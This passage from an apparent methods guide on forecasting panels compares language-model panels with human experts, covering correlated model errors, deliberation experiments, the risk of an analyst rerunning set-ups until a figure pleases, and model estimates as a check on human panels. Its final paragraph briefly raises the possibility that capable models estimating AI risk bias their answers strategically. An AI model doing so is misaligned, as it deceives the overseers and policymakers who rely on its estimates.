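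A persona can change which arguments a model brings up, but the model's knowledge and blind spots stay the same. If it has the wrong idea of how ransomware gangs recruit, all ten personas have it. Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026), in *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, measured the effect with 15 models and 529 questions that call for a rough guess at a quantity. The errors of two answers from the same model had a correlation of about 0.91. By the same reasoning as the earlier variance formula, n answers whose errors correlate at r are worth

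n / (1 + (n − 1) × r)

independent ones. Ten answers from one model are therefore worth 1.09, and thirty are worth 1.10. Answers from different models correlated at 0.59, which makes ten of them worth about 1.6.

Human panels have the same problem to a lesser degree. At the rough correlation of 0.47 estimated earlier for the reef scientists, ten people are equivalent to 1.9 independent ones. The comparison with models is loose because the questions were quite different, but it suggests that ten different models might not be much worse than ten similar experts, whereas ten copies of one model are barely better than one.

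Those 15 models were fairly small, and none was a leading commercial system. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested nine larger models from seven families on classifying how pairs of sentences relate. Together, their votes were worth about two independent votes. On one set of questions, the panel was wrong in 9% of the cases where all nine agreed, whereas independent judges of the same accuracy would almost never agree on a wrong answer. More accurate models may not solve this, since *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that they share more of their errors.

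### When deliberation between models helps

*The Wisdom of Deliberating AI Crowds* (December 2025) tested whether models' forecasts improve after they read each other's. Groups of three models answered 202 yes-or-no questions that had resolved after the models' training ended. Each model gave a probability and its reasons, read those of the whole group, and answered again. The groups were either three different models (GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini Pro 2.5) or three copies of one. Either all three members got the same background information, or each got a different part of it.

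The researchers scored the group's median with log loss, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability given to what happened. Lower scores are better, and a forecast of 50% scores 0.69.

| Group | Information | First round | Second round | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Different models | Shared | 0.501 | 0.481 | −0.020 |
| Different models | Divided | 0.475 | 0.453 | −0.022 |
| Copies of one model | Shared | 0.525 | 0.545 | +0.020 |
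| Copies of one model | Divided | 0.517 | 0.525 | +0.008 |

Only the change in the first row was statistically significant, and it would not have been if the researchers had corrected for four comparisons. It was also small, amounting to a rise from 60.6% to 61.8% in the typical probability given to the right answer. The background information didn't noticeably improve the first forecasts, so the experiment couldn't show whether dividing useful evidence helps.

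Li, Tao and colleagues (2026), in *Diverse Evidence, Better Forecasts*, gave three copies of one model up to 20 documents on each of 250 prediction-market questions. In one version, every copy read all the documents and saw the others' probabilities. In the other, every copy read the same half of the documents, each also had some of the rest to itself, and the copies exchanged reasons and documents but no numbers. The first version had a Brier score of 0.182 and the second 0.165 (lower is better, and always answering 50% scores 0.25). A forecaster who knew only what share of the questions resolved yes, and gave that share as the probability for every question, would have scored 0.178, which is better than the copies that read everything.

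This supports the earlier guess that discussion helps when panellists know different things, at least for models. Hiding the estimates also mattered. Copies that all read the full evidence and exchanged only their reasons also scored 0.165, though dividing the evidence still gave a clear advantage on a second set of questions. A facilitator could try the same with people by circulating the reasons before the estimates.

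Some of the gain from a second round comes from revision alone. Fortuna and Bertalanič ran the control that the reef study lacked, in which models revised their answers without seeing anyone else's. These models improved at least as much as those that saw their peers' answers. In the main experiment, three rounds of debate removed 93% of the disagreement within groups of five, yet the final answers were only about 2% more accurate than a single model's.

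Mixed groups did better in *The Wisdom of Artificial Deliberative Crowds*, where three small models from different companies forecast 44 results at the 2026 football World Cup. Averaging the groups' agreed forecasts beat averaging the separate forecasts on 31 of the 44, and was about as accurate as a betting market with much fresher information, but Google's model alone did better than the groups. Google's model was also the best at counting disks in a jar, while Anthropic's was the best at judging scientific papers, so a mixed panel is a reasonable choice for an analyst who doesn't know which model to trust.

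### Running the panel until the answer pleases

An analyst can rerun a panel of language models within minutes to test whether rewording a question changes the result. But the analyst can also keep changing the wording, the personas, the model or the order of the evidence until the result looks right. Human panels prevent this because repeated rounds are expensive and try everyone's patience.

Suppose the pest agency pays for extra traps only if the risk exceeds 4%, and one reasonable set-up in ten gives a figure below that. If the set-ups vary independently, an analyst who tries 20 has an 88% chance (1 − 0.9²⁰) of getting at least one figure below 4%. The 20 runs cost $220 at $11 each. The analyst can then report only the run that gave the low figure, accurately and in full, and a reader will see nothing wrong with it.

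In a related use of language models, imitating survey respondents, the results can depend heavily on the set-up. Cummins (2025), in *The threat of analytic flexibility in using large language models*, re-examined a published study that had used a model this way. Across 66 defensible set-ups, the correlation between the simulated and human patterns of answers ranged from 0.23 to 0.84.

Lorenz and Fritz's ransom question shows how hard it can be to separate a repair from an adjustment. They reworded the question and ran it again, and every persona's first estimate was then within 6% of $550,000. This was a proper repair, because the original wording was ambiguous and they published both results. But they found the fault by investigating an answer that differed from the human panel's. A misreading that brought the models closer to the humans would have been much easier to miss.

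The earlier rules for revising inputs therefore matter more here. The team should choose the model version, personas, wording, evidence and number of runs in advance, and test its prompts on practice questions instead of the real ones. It should keep every run, including abandoned ones, and report the average and range of all planned runs. It should record each later rerun on its own line in the change log.

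### A check on the human panel

AI forecasters now equal or beat the best humans on ordinary questions, according to *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026). In a tournament described in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026), ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best AI systems by 0.26 points per question, a difference well within chance. A year earlier, the gap had been 20 points. A team of all 274 AI systems trailed the professionals by 12 points, so adding weaker members made the team worse.

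Alexander's list of open problems includes conditional forecasts, however, and risk models such as the pest chain are full of those.

Models are most useful to a small panel before it meets and after the panellists have given their private first estimates. Before the meeting, models can answer the draft questionnaire a few times under different personas. If some personas multiply by the payment rate and others don't, the wording needs work, and the organisers learn this without using any expert's time. After the first estimates, the facilitator can add arguments from models that no panellist raised, labelled as coming from models. Showing these arguments earlier would anchor the panellists. The models should come from different companies, and their estimates should be reported beside the panel's result, not included in its average.

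As with two human panels, the agency would learn less from agreement between the citrus panel and the models than from disagreement, because both may be relying on the same published reports.

The main reason not to rely on models alone is that a human expert may know something that isn't in the evidence file. Oak knew about the outbreak from one port's records. A model would have known about it only if somebody had put those records in the file, and the organisers hadn't heard of the outbreak.

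An analyst also cannot correct the models' estimates with a standard factor, because they can be either lower or higher than those of human experts. *Evaluating the Reliability of Multiple Large Language Models in Risk Assessment* (2026) found that five models consistently rated cybersecurity risks lower than senior experts did, whereas Opus's estimate of the number of ransomware gangs was nearly six times the human panel's.

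Jackson and colleagues add two objections. When the subject is the risk from AI, the models are estimating the dangers of systems like themselves, and more capable models might bias their answers strategically. Policymakers may also distrust an estimate that no human expert has endorsed, even if it is accurate. Jackson and colleagues suggest combining model estimates with human oversight. In a small agency, one inspector could read the models' reasons, check them against the port's records, and sign the estimate.
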